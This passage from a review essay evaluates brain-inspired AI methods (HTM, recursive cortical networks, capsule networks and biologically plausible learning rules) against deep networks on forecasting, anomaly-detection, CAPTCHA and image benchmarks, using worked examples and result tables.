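The tuned LSTM's error was 27% lower than the best HTM's. Struye and Latré give 32%, but that figure includes readings they had used for tuning. A faster version of the LSTM, with an error of 0.312, ran in 50 seconds, compared with 72 for the best HTM and 276 for HTM with its sequence memory.

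Switching off HTM's sequence memory, the part that was supposed to set it apart, improved its forecasts. The best LSTM did not use its memory either, since it received the last 75 readings all at once and was reset for each forecast. A feedforward network did just as well. A system can forecast the taxi data well from recent counts, the time and the day, so the data can't show the value of either kind of sequence memory.

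Struye and Latré also withheld the time and day from both models. The LSTM's error rose by about an eighth, while HTM's rose to nearly twice the naive forecast's. They concluded that HTM could not find the daily pattern by itself, but they ran this test on the version without sequence memory, which had no access to earlier readings. The result is therefore weak evidence about the complete system.

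Another of Struye and Latré's experiments gave HTM some support. It used the number of comments per hour on Reddit, which grew from a few hundred in 2007 to over 50,000 in 2015. HTM adapted to this growth with only a wider range of output values, and its error was 0.541. The tuned LSTM's error was 0.948, hardly better than the naive forecast's, because they had scaled its inputs to suit the early, small numbers. When they rescaled the data in successive windows, a standard change to the data preparation, the LSTM's error fell to 0.311, well below HTM's.

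### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta also created a benchmark for the task it thought suited HTM best, spotting unusual events in a data stream as they happen. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which has 58 data files with about 365,000 readings, including processor use on servers, temperatures inside an industrial machine and activity on social media. People labelled the anomalies according to written rules.

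A detector reads each file in order and can't look ahead. It may use the first 15% to learn without being scored. Around each labelled anomaly is a window, and the windows in a file together cover about 10% of its length. Only the first detection inside a window counts, and it earns more the earlier it comes. Missed anomalies and false alarms lose points. In Lavin and Ahmad's example, a detection at the very start of a window earns almost 1 point, two distant false alarms cost 0.11 each, and one just after the window costs 0.09, for a total of 0.69. The benchmark adds up these points over all the files to get a raw total, S, and rescales it:

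score = 100 × (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

where S₀ is the total for a detector that never raises an alarm and S₁ is the total for a perfect one. Two other versions of the score penalise false alarms or missed anomalies more heavily.

The HTM detector compared each reading with the network's predictions and raised an alarm when the errors were unusually large for that stream. It scored 64.7, ahead of detectors from Twitter (47.1) and the online shop Etsy (35.7). Random alarms scored 16.8. In the machine-temperature file, only HTM detected a subtle change before a catastrophic failure. These were encouraging results on a useful task, but the other detectors were statistical tools rather than deep networks.

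Felix Andrews, who had written another version of HTM, tried to find out which parts of the winning model mattered. In *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), a post on the blog fxai, Andrews reported a score of 64.6 for a model with only first-order memory, compared with 65.3 for Numenta's model at the time. In a related experiment, using 32 cells per column lowered the score by 2.6 points, and removing the time of day lowered it by 3.8. Andrews acknowledged that the new program might have subtle faults, but knew of no real problem where HTM's higher-order memory had shown a benefit. One possible reason was that readings taken at fixed intervals don't form meaningful steps the way letters do. A sudden event can spread over many readings, each only slightly different from the last.

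The taxi and anomaly results are more damaging together than separately, because two outside groups, working with different programs on different tasks, found that HTM did at least as well without the memory for context that lets it predict D after A-B-C and Y after X-B-C. That memory clearly helped in only one test here, the artificial sequences.

Later scores also reduced HTM's lead. htm-community's *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, a volunteer-maintained version of the benchmark, lists Numenta's improved detector at about 70. It lists the simple threshold check that Numenta built into that detector at 50.8 on its own, higher than the Twitter or Etsy detectors. HTM and the rest of the detector added about 20 points, which is a real gain, but much of the margin over the first rivals came from a check that doesn't model the cortex. A newer detector called ARTime ranks first, with 74.9, in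 ecosyste.ms' *nab*, a copy of the official scoreboard.

### Wu and Keogh's criticism

Wu and Keogh, of the University of California, Riverside, argued in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) that the benchmark could not support any such ranking. They examined four popular data collections, including Numenta's, and called a problem trivial if a single line of code could solve it using only basic operations such as averages and differences. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's collection this way. They praised the variety of Numenta's collection but wrote, without giving a count, that most of its examples "readily yield to a single line of code".

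Wu and Keogh also questioned the labels. Numenta's collection includes New York taxi data with five labelled anomalies: the city marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and a large protest march. They attributed the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day. A detector that found several of the unlabelled events would lose points and could score lower than one that found nothing. Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers abandon all four collections and discount papers that relied on them.

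In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, a Numenta forum thread about the paper, one member replied that a fair test would run the same line of code on all 58 files. This is a good objection, because Wu and Keogh had chosen separate numbers for each Yahoo series, whereas Numenta's rules require the same settings for every stream, as *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) explains. But the threshold check followed those rules and still scored 50.8, so simple methods can do fairly well even with fixed settings. The objection also doesn't address the problem with the labels. Another member had first advised others not to worry about the paper, but after looking at the taxi data and writing to one of the paper's authors, decided that this judgement had been too harsh.

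Researchers still raise these complaints. *PaAno* (2026) describes inconsistent labels and unrealistic anomalies in several common collections, and uses a corrected benchmark. The criticism also undermines many claims for deep learning. Wu and Keogh knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep networks beat much simpler methods at detecting anomalies. Their complaint about labels does not affect the taxi forecasts, because a forecast is scored against the passenger count that followed.

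### Were standard benchmarks the wrong test?

Against critics such as LeCun, HTM's supporters could argue that MNIST and ImageNet didn't test what HTM was designed to do. On those benchmarks, a system learns from labelled pictures in no meaningful order and stops learning before the test. HTM was meant to learn without labels from a stream of data whose patterns change, and to keep learning while it made predictions. Lavin and Ahmad argued that artificially splitting data into training and test sets isn't a proper way to evaluate such a system. Cui and colleagues added that most forecasting benchmarks assume the future will resemble the past.

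When a newcomer asked on Numenta's forum whether anyone had tried HTM on ImageNet, a member compared deep learning and HTM to a racing car and a dump truck, which may have similar engines but do different jobs. In this discussion, *Has anyone tested Numenta on well-known benchmarks?*, the member also asked how deep networks would do on HTM's problems, and said that HTM could learn a transition from a single exposure. (With the settings Cui and colleagues published, a new connection needs several.)

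The comparison with vehicles also gives a reason to test HTM on standard benchmarks. A buyer who knows a dump truck's top speed can decide whether the extra load is worth the lower speed. A poor benchmark score would show how much accuracy HTM gives up, and a second test could show what a user gains in exchange, such as faster adaptation or less tuning. Without the first score, nobody can judge the trade. The lack of tests also hampered HTM's own developers. Andrews called the absence of standard problems the most frustrating thing about working on HTM, and welcomed Numenta's benchmark because developers could finally see which parts of a model helped.

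HTM's supporters were right that image benchmarks don't test continuous learning, and HTM had some of the strengths they described. It learned in one pass, worked on very different data with the same settings, and adapted to the growth of Reddit when a tuned LSTM failed. These strengths could matter to a company with thousands of data streams and nobody to tune a model for each.

But Numenta chose the taxi and anomaly tests to suit HTM. Both used streams with changing patterns and no image labels. On the taxi test, a properly built LSTM was clearly better. On the anomaly test, HTM led for a time, but a simpler memory did as well and the labels were doubtful. The defence therefore explains why a low score on an image benchmark such as ImageNet would not have settled the matter, but not why HTM failed to show a lasting advantage on tests chosen to suit it. A better test would use long, changing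 streams in which distant context matters, and would let the deep networks update continuously too. Numenta's artificial sequences came closest to this, and HTM did best there, but only against LSTMs with 20 memory units.

### Numenta's sparse deep networks

Numenta then turned to applying sparsity, one of the main ideas in HTM, to ordinary deep networks. It stopped active work on the HTM software and now keeps it on GitHub as an archive marked "legacy". Volunteers at htm-community started their own version of the anomaly benchmark, partly because work on the original had slowed. Work on Hawkins's ideas about the cortex continued separately in the Thousand Brains Project.

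In an ordinary deep network, most weights are nonzero. A sparse network sets many weights to zero, limits how many units can be active at once, or does both. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero and a tenth of the units are active, only about a hundredth of the multiplications affect the result, and suitable software or hardware can skip the rest. Sparsity is a feature of the cortex that engineers can adopt while keeping backpropagation and much of their existing software.

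The best-known figure from this period is a 123-fold speed-up in inference (running a network after training), which Numenta announced in January 2023. An Intel product page that links to the announcement also links to Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions, circuits that accelerate the same kind of arithmetic, so sparsity may account for only part of the gain.

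## Recursive cortical networks and capsule networks, 2013 to 2023

While Numenta worked on data streams, Vicarious and Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google continued to work on vision. Each group published results in which its models outperformed deep networks on tasks the group had chosen. Dileep George founded Vicarious after leaving Numenta. Hinton's team kept backpropagation but changed the architecture.

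In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs, with success rates of up to 90%. Security researchers usually regard a type of CAPTCHA as broken once a program can solve 1% of them. Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* pointed out that other groups had broken CAPTCHAs before. Luis von Ahn, who created the CAPTCHA, told the magazine that the accuracy was "a little on the higher end" but that breaking one did not show that a program thinks like a human. Vicarious did not publish the details until 2017, so outsiders had little to check when LeCun criticised the company in 2014.

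### How a recursive cortical network represents an image

The recursive cortical network (RCN) is a generative model, which means that it describes how objects and their parts could produce an image. To recognise something, it works backwards from the pixels to find the objects and parts that best account for them.

An RCN describes an object's outline separately from its surface. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, took this idea from the visual cortex, where some columns respond mainly to edges at particular angles and others to patches of surface. They point out that people recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one, so knowledge of an object's shape can't depend much on its usual colour or texture. In the model, neighbouring patches of surface tend to look alike unless a contour runs between them.

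The outlines come from a hierarchy in which layers of features alternate with layers of pools. A feature is a fixed combination of parts. A pool selects one of several slightly different versions of a part, such as the same line segment in different positions. In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025) give the example of a square, which consists of four corners, each made of four short line segments.

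If each pool's choice were independent of the others, the segments of a corner could separate and break the outline. George thinks that convolutional networks and the first HTM both have this weakness. RCN adds lateral connections between neighbouring pools to favour combinations of choices that keep the outline continuous. The visual cortex also has long lateral connections, between columns that respond most strongly to similar angles, and many neuroscientists think these help people to see a broken line as one contour.

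RCN learns without backpropagation. *Recursive Cortical Network*, a personal website's guide to the public code, describes how the program stores a new shape. The program finds an edge, ignores everything else within a certain radius, and records the edge's angle and position. It repeats this until it has a short list of edges that describes the whole outline.

### How top-down inference explains an image

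RCN reads an image using belief propagation, in which connected parts of the model exchange messages about how likely each feature is. In a small example from George and colleagues' 2025 paper, an image has three pixels, all of them on. Feature A would turn on pixels 1 and 2, feature B all three, and feature C pixels 2 and 3.

1. **Up.** Each pixel passes its evidence to every feature that could have caused it. A, B and C all look likely.
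2. **Down.** Each feature passes its new probability back to the pixels it would turn on.
3. **Up again.** The model now divides the evidence from each pixel among the competing features and gives more to the likelier ones. B accounts for all three pixels by itself, so A and C lose their support.

Statisticians call this explaining away. With letters, too, a group of strokes may look like an "m" during the upward pass, until the downward and sideways messages show that "un" fits the whole image better. Explaining away also helps with hidden parts. George told Jefferson Public Radio (2017) that the model can infer that part of an A is missing because it is behind a B.

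The downward messages in RCN are predictions, which it combines with the evidence according to how the possible causes interact, rather than subtracting them from the input as Rao and Ballard's network did. RCN therefore needs feedback to interpret an image, whereas the first HTM achieved most of its scores without it.

### The CAPTCHA results and the comparison with deep networks

George and eleven co-authors published the recursive cortical network in Science in 2017. According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's CAPTCHAs, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. When the company tuned a model to a single style, accuracy was as high as 90%. Inside Science's *BRIEF* (2017) reported that people solved 87.4% of the reCAPTCHAs.

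RCN's small training set was more remarkable than its accuracy. RCN learned from clean letters in ordinary fonts, and for reCAPTCHA it needed only five undistorted examples of each character. A convolutional network needed a training set 50,000 times as large, according to the paper's summary, which the blog post *Recursive Cortical Networks* (2017) reproduces. The convolutional network's accuracy also fell when the researchers moved the letters slightly further apart, while RCN still recognized them well.

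George reports in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* that RCN also beat the best deep networks on a benchmark of text in natural scenes, such as street signs, with 300 times less training data. RCN learned MNIST digits from one or a few examples each, and clutter in the test images harmed it less than it harmed the deep networks. Spanier (2018), reviewing the paper for a computer-vision magazine, was impressed that it "goes against the current" and relied entirely on methods from before 2006.

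The comparison with deep networks soon looked weaker. Vicarious had released its reCAPTCHA images, 500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In December 2018, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed trained a convolutional network on 475 of the training images and used the other 25 to monitor it (*Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*).

| Reader | CAPTCHAs with any mistake | Characters misread |
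|---|---|---|
| RCN | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| Humans | 12.6% | not given |
| Convolutional network, original images only | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Convolutional network, with altered copies of the images | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| Larger convolutional network, with altered copies | 12.3% | 2.0% |

*Errors on Vicarious's reCAPTCHA test set, from Yousef and colleagues.*

The convolutional network had a harder task than RCN because it had to distinguish capitals from small letters and worked from images at half the resolution. The factor of 50,000 therefore applied only to one convolutional network and one way of training it. A better-designed network trained with altered copies of a few hundred images matched human performance.

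However, Yousef and colleagues' network was trained on reCAPTCHAs and tested on more of them, while RCN learned from clean letters and used one model to read all four styles. A fairer comparison might have used the version of RCN that Vicarious tuned to a single style, but the company did not say on which style that version scored 90%. Yousef and colleagues also did not repeat the letter-spacing test, so their result does little to challenge RCN's main strength, coping with unfamiliar changes.

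Needing little data is also less of an advantage when labelled data is easy to produce. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes deep networks that learned from CAPTCHAs generated by a program, which supplied as many labelled examples as the researchers wanted. The networks were fast and very accurate, but brittle when the test images differed from the generated ones. Engineers therefore had little reason to switch to RCN if they knew the CAPTCHA style in advance, and more reason if the style changed often.

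### Why RCN did not spread

RCN's published scores were not enough to answer LeCun's question about ImageNet. The datasets Vicarious listed were four types of CAPTCHA, plus MNIST in its original form and with added noise or occlusions. These datasets and the scene-text benchmark tested recognition of letters and digits, which have clear outlines and few parts. None of them required a system to tell a dog from a truck in an ordinary photograph, where fur, shadows and a busy background can matter as much as the outline.

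George and his co-authors thought such comparisons missed the purpose of the work. In 2020 they said they wanted one model that could classify objects, separate them from the background, fill in missing parts and reason about overlaps, without retraining for each task. They accepted that a unified model might perform worse than specialised ones in the short term, but expected it to outperform them eventually because it needed less data and generalised better.

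They also acknowledged that getting belief propagation to work on a model with many loops takes trial and careful scheduling, since no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximately correct answer. Learning the structure of such complex models remained "a significant challenge". A researcher who wanted to move from digits to photographs could add layers and data to a deep network and learn the features through backpropagation, but with RCN would probably have had to design new structure and check that inference still worked.

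The public code was of limited help. One user's copy, *science rcn*, describes the program as an unoptimised two-level model for MNIST. The user also noted that it sometimes crashed with larger training sets.

In 2017 RCN beat deep networks on several published tests with a tiny fraction of their data, a much stronger record than HTM's, so low scores can't be the whole reason so few researchers adopted it. But its lead on reCAPTCHA lasted little more than a year, all its wins were on text and digits, and nobody had shown how to extend it to the problems most vision researchers were working on. The benchmark explanation still holds in a narrower form. Researchers wanted evidence that a method would keep improving on harder tasks, and good scores on easy ones did not provide it.

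Alphabet, Google's parent company, acquired Vicarious in 2022 and merged it into its robotics subsidiary Intrinsic, according to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023). George and several of his co-authors went to Google DeepMind, where they returned to using RCN as a theory of the brain. In their 2025 paper, George and colleagues use it to propose functions for the layers of the cortex and for the thalamus, and to explain illusions in which people see edges or colours that are not in the picture. They rely on the 2017 results for evidence that the method works on real tasks.

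### Hinton's objection to pooling

Hinton, who had helped to popularise backpropagation and build AlexNet, came to a similar problem from within deep learning. He disliked pooling, a basic part of convolutional networks. In a public question-and-answer session in 2014, summarised in KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*, he called it a mistake and said that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster."

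Pooling makes a network tolerant of small shifts by discarding a feature's exact position, but position can matter. A loop and a tail make a 6 or a 9 depending on which is on top, and a network that pools too much may confuse the two. Hinton proposed replacing single units with capsules, small groups of units that would preserve information about position. He compared them to cortical columns.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) also argues that, when the viewpoint changes, convolutional networks have a built-in way to handle shifts in an object's position but not changes in its rotation, size or stretching. They therefore need extra detectors or extra training examples for each combination of these three properties. Ten settings for each property would give 1,000 combinations. Sabour and colleagues thought this exponential growth might eventually end the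 use of convolutional networks.

### Routing by agreement, step by step

A capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size, angle and stroke thickness. If a digit is tilted, the arrow should turn but keep its length.

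A probability can't exceed 1, so the network shrinks each capsule's total input, s, with a squashing function:

v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|)

Here v is the output and |s| is the length of s. An input of length 1 gives an output of length 0.5, and a very long input gives an output just under 1. The direction stays the same.

Capsules send their outputs to the layer above by a procedure called routing by agreement. Suppose each of two lower capsules could belong to either of two higher capsules, A and B.

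1. **Predict.** Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix for A and another for B. The results are predictions of what A's and B's vectors should be. Suppose that all four predictions have length 1. The two for A are identical, while the two for B point in opposite directions.
2. **Divide equally.** Each lower capsule begins by giving half its weight to A and half to B. The two halves for A add up to a vector of length 1, which the squashing function reduces to 0.5. The two for B cancel out.
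3. **Measure agreement.** The procedure multiplies each prediction by the output of the higher capsule (a scalar product, which is large when two long arrows point the same way). This gives 0.5 for A and 0 for B.
4. **Shift the weight.** It adds these values to a running score for each connection and converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. About 62% of each lower capsule's output now goes to A.
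5. **Repeat.** In the second round A's length rises to 0.61 and its share to 75%. In the third its length reaches 0.69, and B is still at zero.

When two parts imply the same position and angle for a whole, that is good evidence that the whole is there. The network recalculates the shares for every image, so in principle they form a tree that assigns each part to its object. Routing, like belief propagation in RCN, takes several passes and lets the higher level influence the interpretation of the lower one. The capsule network differs from RCN in that it learns its matrices by backpropagation.

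### The 2017 results on digits and photographs

Sabour and colleagues built a small network with an ordinary convolutional layer, a layer of 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each, and a layer of ten capsules of 16 numbers each, one for every digit. Routing took place only between the two capsule layers. They also trained a second network to redraw the image from the correct digit's capsule, so that the capsule would keep details of the digit's shape.

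On MNIST, the capsule network got 0.25% of the 10,000 test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights, a difference of 14 digits. Redrawing accounted for much of this difference. It lowered the error from 0.34% to 0.29% with one round of routing, and from 0.35% to 0.25% with three.

Routing made a larger difference on overlapping digits, the task that suited it best. Sabour and colleagues placed one MNIST digit on top of another, with the boxes around them overlapping by 80% on average. The convolutional network got 8.1% wrong, while the capsule network got 7.5% wrong with one round of routing and 5.2% with three. The capsule network could also redraw the two digits separately, even where they shared pixels.

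To test the effect of viewpoint, the researchers trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on upright digits in different positions, then tested both on affNIST, a set of slightly rotated, stretched or otherwise distorted digits. The capsule network classified 79% correctly and the convolutional network 66%, although both had scored 99.2% on undistorted digits.

Capsule networks did worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Seven networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, which Sabour and colleagues said was about what convolutional networks achieved when first tried on that benchmark. They blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network is meant to account for everything in the picture. They compared capsule research to research on recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000. They thought capsules were a better basic idea but still needed "a lot more small insights"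 to beat a mature technology.

### Later tests of robustness

Many researchers looked for those insights. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) devotes a long section to the routing methods they proposed. They had a practical reason to seek new methods, because routing was slow and awkward to run on existing accelerators. By May 2018, *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* had identified this slowness as the obstacle to using capsules on tasks the size of ImageNet.

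Gu, Tresp and Hu also cast doubt on the claimed advantages of capsule networks in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021). They tested the components of a capsule network separately and found that some helped it cope with distorted images, while others made it worse. When they added the useful components to simple convolutional networks, these became more robust than the capsule network. The 13-point lead on affNIST was real, but it did not show that capsules were necessary.

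*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) cites two other studies that cast doubt on the value of routing. One, from 2019, found that neither routing nor additional layers improved accuracy. The other, from 2020, found that removing routing made capsule networks better at handling distortion. Two more groups found that adversarial attacks, small image changes designed to cause mistakes, fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones.

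### Why capsules do not scale

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested whether capsule networks build trees of parts and wholes. They trained 121 architectures of different sizes on digits and CIFAR-10. Their main example had four layers of 16 capsules, followed by ten output capsules, and reached 99.2% accuracy on digits. They trained it ten times and averaged the results.

The capsules did not form a tree. Every capsule in the lowest layer was active for every image, though each was supposed to respond only when its part was present. A capsule in the second or third layer could be routed to as many as 16 parents, but by the researchers' measure it effectively used fewer than two, and the route hardly depended on the image. When the researchers rotated, shifted or resized a digit, the capsules' lengths changed as well as their directions, so the same object produced a different pattern of activity.

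Many capsules also stopped working. On average, 14.9 of the 16 capsules in the second layer remained in use, but only 7.0 in the third and 5.9 in the fourth, too few for each of the ten digits to have its own capsule. In some other networks, up to 84% of a layer's capsules had stopped working.

Some capsules fell out of use because of a credit assignment problem. The correction to a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the correction to its activity is proportional to the values in the matrix. If both become very small, both corrections almost vanish and the capsule can't recover. The output capsules avoid this because the training labels act on them directly. Giving every connection an equal, fixed share kept all the capsules in use and produced better accuracy than routing.

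The number of weights also grew quickly with layer size. Every pair of capsules in adjacent layers has its own matrix, so a layer with 100 input capsules and 100 output capsules of 16 numbers each needs 2.56 million weights (100² × 16²). Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use self-attention, which also compares vectors and turns the results into shares. But self-attention applies the same few matrices to every vector, so it needs far fewer weights. Mitterreiter and colleagues suggest this may be one reason researchers preferred it.

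The best ImageNet result found for any capsule network was 60.07% top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess. It came from a 2019 variant with a different routing method. A transformer-based system reached 90.88% and a convolutional network 90.02%, though both were two or three years newer. Nobody had shown that the original capsule network worked on ImageNet.

Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded that capsule networks of this type probably can't scale beyond toy problems. Their evidence against the original routing method is strong, and they expect similar methods to share its faults. Their evidence bears less on the general idea of representing parts and wholes, which has no agreed definition and many possible versions. In 2021 Hinton proposed a version without routing, called GLOM, which nobody had built when Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote.

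Capsule networks received wide attention, so neglect can't explain their lack of success. Hinton was among the most famous people in the field, the first results came from Google, and dozens of researchers tried new routing methods, deeper networks and larger datasets. This attention, which supporters of HTM wanted for their own method, exposed the faults of capsules sooner. Some researchers are still working on capsules. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the original routing procedure settles on a stable answer, but instability was not what kept capsules from working on large photographs.

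## Tests of brain-like learning rules, 2014 to 2026

While Hinton's team worked on capsules, other researchers kept ordinary layers of units and looked for a learning rule that a brain might use. Tests of these rules are cleaner than tests of HTM or RCN because researchers can train the same network once with backpropagation and once with the new rule, then compare the scores.

### Feedback alignment

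In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), an early version of their 2016 paper, Lillicrap and colleagues reported that a network could learn without return connections that match its forward ones. They compared their rule, feedback alignment, with backpropagation in a network with one hidden layer. Backpropagation calculates the errors of the hidden units as Wᵀe, where e is the error at the output and W holds the weights from the hidden units to the output. Feedback alignment replaces Wᵀ with R, a matrix of random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 that stay fixed throughout training.

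In the small network described earlier, the output was 0.2 too low, and backpropagation gave errors of 0.4 for hidden unit A and −0.2 for B.

1. Feedback alignment multiplies the shortfall by the fixed random numbers, say 0.3 and 0.4, instead of the upper weights, 2 and −1. The errors are now 0.06 and 0.08.
2. Each lower weight changes in proportion to its unit's error times the input, as before. A moves in the right direction. B moves in the wrong one, because more activity in B lowers the output.
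3. Each upper weight changes in proportion to the shortfall times the hidden unit's activity, also as before. B is active and the output is too low, so B's weight rises from −1 towards zero, and it rises faster as B becomes more active. If it ever turns positive, the feedback to B will have the right sign.

Over many examples, changes like these tend to bring the forward weights into rough agreement with the random ones, which makes the feedback useful. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) simplified the wiring by sending the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random connections. This did almost as well as backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR in fully connected networks, where each unit receives signals from the whole layer below.

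But feedback alignment already had trouble with depth. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) reports that the original version learned poorly in a network of only five layers when trained on MNIST one image at a time.

### Target propagation

Target propagation sends desired activities down the network instead of errors.

1. The correct answer becomes the target for the top layer.
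2. A separate set of return connections learns to run each layer backwards, estimating the activity of the lower layer from that of the upper one. These connections turn the target for one layer into a target for the layer below.
3. Each layer adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

The return connections never invert a layer perfectly, so researchers usually add a correction and call the method difference target propagation:

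target for layer l = g(target for layer l+1) + [h − g(activity of layer l+1)]

Here g is the learned inverse and h is the current activity of layer l. Suppose a unit has an activity of 0.5, but the inverse gives 0.45 from the activity of the layer above and 0.6 from that layer's target. The corrected target is 0.6 + (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.65. If the layer above already matched its target, the corrected target would be 0.5 and the unit would stay the same. Without the correction, it would drift to 0.45 even though no change was needed.

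Classification causes a further difficulty because, with ten classes, the top layer has only ten possible targets, too little information to set useful targets for perhaps a thousand units in the layer below. The first version of difference target propagation avoided the problem by using backpropagation to set the targets for that one layer.

### The 2018 test on ImageNet

Until 2018 nobody had tested these rules on a problem as hard as ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that had made deep networks famous. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues at DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto did so in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. The group included Lillicrap and Hinton, so hostility to the rules is an unlikely explanation for the poor results.

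They tested feedback alignment, Nøkland's direct version of it, and several kinds of target propagation. One was a new "simplified" kind that used no backpropagation, and another gave the simplified kind 512 extra output units to make its targets more varied. They used both fully connected networks and locally connected ones, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. They included locally connected networks because they knew of no evidence that neurons could share weights. The ImageNet network had seven locally connected layers.

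If anything, the comparison favored target propagation. Bartunov and colleagues chose the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to suit it, then tuned the settings for each rule separately, trying 60 random combinations and training for up to 500 passes through the data.

| Learning rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, first guess | ImageNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.17% | 32.41% | 71.43% | 49.07% |
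| Feedback alignment | 1.26% | 37.44% | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 2.05% | 44.41% | not run | not run |
| Difference target propagation | 1.46% | 39.47% | 98.34% | 94.56% |
| Simplified target propagation | 1.90% | 45.66% | 99.28% | 97.15% |
| Backpropagation with shared weights | 1.01% | 31.87% | 63.93% | 40.17% |

*Test errors in locally connected networks, except for the last row, from Bartunov and colleagues. Each target propagation row gives the better of two training schedules where they ran both.*

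Feedback alignment was within a tenth of a percentage point of backpropagation on MNIST, but 5 points behind on CIFAR-10 and almost 22 behind on ImageNet. Difference target propagation was 0.3 points behind on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet, where its first guess was right less than 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Direct feedback alignment needs a connection from every output to every hidden unit, and with these connections the ImageNet network did not fit in a graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory.

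The CIFAR-10 results also suggest what went wrong. In fully connected networks, the rules performed similarly, with test errors of 41.3% for backpropagation, 42.0% for feedback alignment and 42.3% for difference target propagation. Switching to local connections cut the error by 9 points for backpropagation, but by less than 5 for feedback alignment and 3 for target propagation. In the locally connected networks, backpropagation misclassified 0.8% of the training photographs, while feedback alignment misclassified 17% and target propagation 29%, so the alternative rules were failing to learn the training examples.

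The results in the ImageNet column may not be final. Even backpropagation scored far below what AlexNet had achieved six years earlier, partly because Bartunov and colleagues had to shrink the network to keep the computation manageable without shared weights. On ImageNet, they also stopped all but the most promising of the 60 runs after ten passes through the training data. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference pointed out that target propagation's errors on CIFAR-10 still seemed to be falling when training stopped, and asked how many times the team had repeated each run. Bartunov and colleagues thought it premature to rule out target propagation, since years of work had gone into designing networks that suit backpropagation. Another group responded with *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, which examines feedback alignment and another rule that relaxes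 the requirement for matching weights.

Bartunov and colleagues considered the objection that ImageNet is the wrong test for a theory of the brain, because a brain has much besides a learning rule, including whatever evolution built in. They replied that people learn complicated tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so the brain probably has a powerful general-purpose way of learning, and a rule too weak for hard tasks is unlikely to be it. The case for such tests is simpler for engineers, who were being offered a replacement for something that already worked.

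### The forward-forward algorithm

In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and gives each layer its own objective, according to *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a study of how these networks train.

1. **Positive pass.** The network receives a real example, such as an image with its correct label written into the input.
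2. **Negative pass.** It receives a false example, such as the same image with a wrong label.
3. **Score.** Each layer calculates its "goodness", G, from the squares of its units' activities.
4. **Adjust.** Each layer changes its weights to raise G on the positive pass and lower it on the negative one.
5. **Normalise.** The layer rescales its activities before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could tell true from false simply by how large they were.

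The loss for one layer is

loss = −log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the goodness on the two passes, θ is a threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. With a threshold of 2, a positive goodness of 3 and a negative one of 1.5, the layer gives the true example a 73% probability of being true and the false one 38%. To classify a new image, one can try every label and keep the one with the highest goodness.

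In forward-forward training, no layer receives information about what later layers need from it. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one deep network. But the computer doesn't have to keep every layer's activities in memory until an error signal comes back.

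Hinton's version classified about 59% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about 35 percentage points behind convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. Others quickly improved it, and by 2026 the best versions were above 90%, which suggested the gap might soon close.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built one of these stronger versions to find out. It reached 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best published forward-forward result when Chen submitted the paper. Chen compared it with a backpropagation network with the same layers and training recipe, plus an extra classifier at each layer.

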